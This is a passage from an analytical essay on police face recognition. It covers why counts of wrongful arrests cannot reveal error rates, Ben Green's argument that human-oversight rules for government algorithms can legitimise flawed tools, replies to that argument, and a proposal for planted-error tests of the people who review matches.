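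### What wrongful arrests cannot show

Neither the count of known wrongful arrests (nine) nor the count of searches is good enough to show that the error rate is tiny. The GAO called its total of 63,000 searches an undercount because the FBI could not fully account for its own searches, and there is no complete count for the thousands of state and local police forces.

The number of wrongful arrests is even less certain. A case enters the count only if somebody learns that police used face recognition, proves that the match was wrong and makes the case public. An innocent person who pleads guilty to get out of jail may never do any of these. The Legal Aid Society, which represents poor defendants in New York, told the city that it had seen seven wrongful arrests involving face recognition in five years. That is nearly as many as the national count, although the two counts may have used different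 definitions.

The known cases also leave out the times when review worked. If an examiner rejects a false match, there is no arrest and usually no news story. Reviewers would have caught 99% of the dangerous errors if they rejected a hundred false matches for every wrongful arrest, but only half if they rejected one. The known arrests show that several checks can fail together, but not how often they do.

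They also cannot show whether face recognition causes more wrongful arrests than it prevents. Witnesses misidentified people long before police had the software, and a correct match may clear someone a witness has wrongly accused. A comparison would need records of all searches, including those that produced no useful lead, and of what happened to each suspect. A police force could start keeping these records now. For each search, it would need to log the probe image, the candidates returned, each reviewer's decision, the other evidence police relied on and the outcome.

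### Do oversight rules make tools safer?

Ben Green, whose experiment with Yiling Chen on risk scores appeared earlier, made the best-known case against relying on these rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Of the 41 policies he examined, some banned decisions made solely by an algorithm, some let officials override the algorithm, and others required "meaningful" human involvement. All of them depend on people's ability to spot an algorithm's mistakes, but Green argues that research mostly shows people can't.

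If he is right, such a rule can do harm as well as failing to help. A government that would otherwise hesitate to buy an unreliable or biased tool can buy it and promise that a person will check the output. The promise makes the tool look acceptable without correcting its faults. It also shifts the blame for mistakes from the officials who bought the tool and the company that built it to the officer or clerk who approved the output.

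Green proposes to reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting a tool, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and then produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would review the agency's case and could reject it. The AI Act requires much less. Article 27 requires public bodies to describe their oversight measures in an assessment before they first use most high-risk systems, but a police force can describe a measure accurately without knowing whether it works.

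Britain's experience closely fits Green's argument. The government knew the algorithm was biased but defended its continued use by pointing to human checks, whose miss rate it did not publish. Less than a year later, inspectors found that some of the people responsible for those checks did not know what a match meant. But Green's claim about human ability is too sweeping for face matching. In Edakoth and colleagues' experiment, untrained volunteers caught about four in five of the hardest false matches when they judged the faces without seeing the software's answer. The evidence supports Green's demand for proof more than the view that review can't work.

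The main reply to Green is that accuracy is not the only reason to have a person decide. A suspect can complain about a named officer, and a court can ask that officer to justify an arrest, but neither can do so with a program. Neil Basu, a former head of Counter Terrorism Policing, relied on a similar idea when he welcomed the British plan for live face recognition "with a real police officer making the final decision a human one", as quoted by the Home Office.

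This is a good reason not to let software order an arrest, but a weaker reason to adopt the software, since the officer was already responsible before the force bought it. The benefit also depends on the suspect finding out what happened. A man who doesn't know that a face search led police to him can't challenge the quality of the still or ask who else was on the candidate list, and missing logs may prevent even his lawyer from doing so. Trevis Williams had people to appeal to, but the case against him continued even after his lawyers produced evidence of his innocence. Responsibility can also fall on the wrong person if a force gives an untrained officer ninety seconds to review the output and then disciplines her for missing an error.

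A more practical objection to Green is that proof takes time and money, and police don't have to prove that many older methods are reliable before using them. If a force waits two years for a perfect study, some crimes it could have solved with the tool will remain unsolved. This justifies keeping the tests modest, but it doesn't justify skipping them. A planted-error test can show within weeks whether a force's reviewers catch most false matches.

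British forces could conveniently run this test before the new algorithm arrives. People may find its false matches harder or easier to recognise than the old one's, so past experience will be a poor guide. A national body could prepare one set of test cases for all forces, which would spare small forces most of the cost. Investigating officers should take the test as well as trained operators, and both should be asked what further evidence they would look for before making an arrest.
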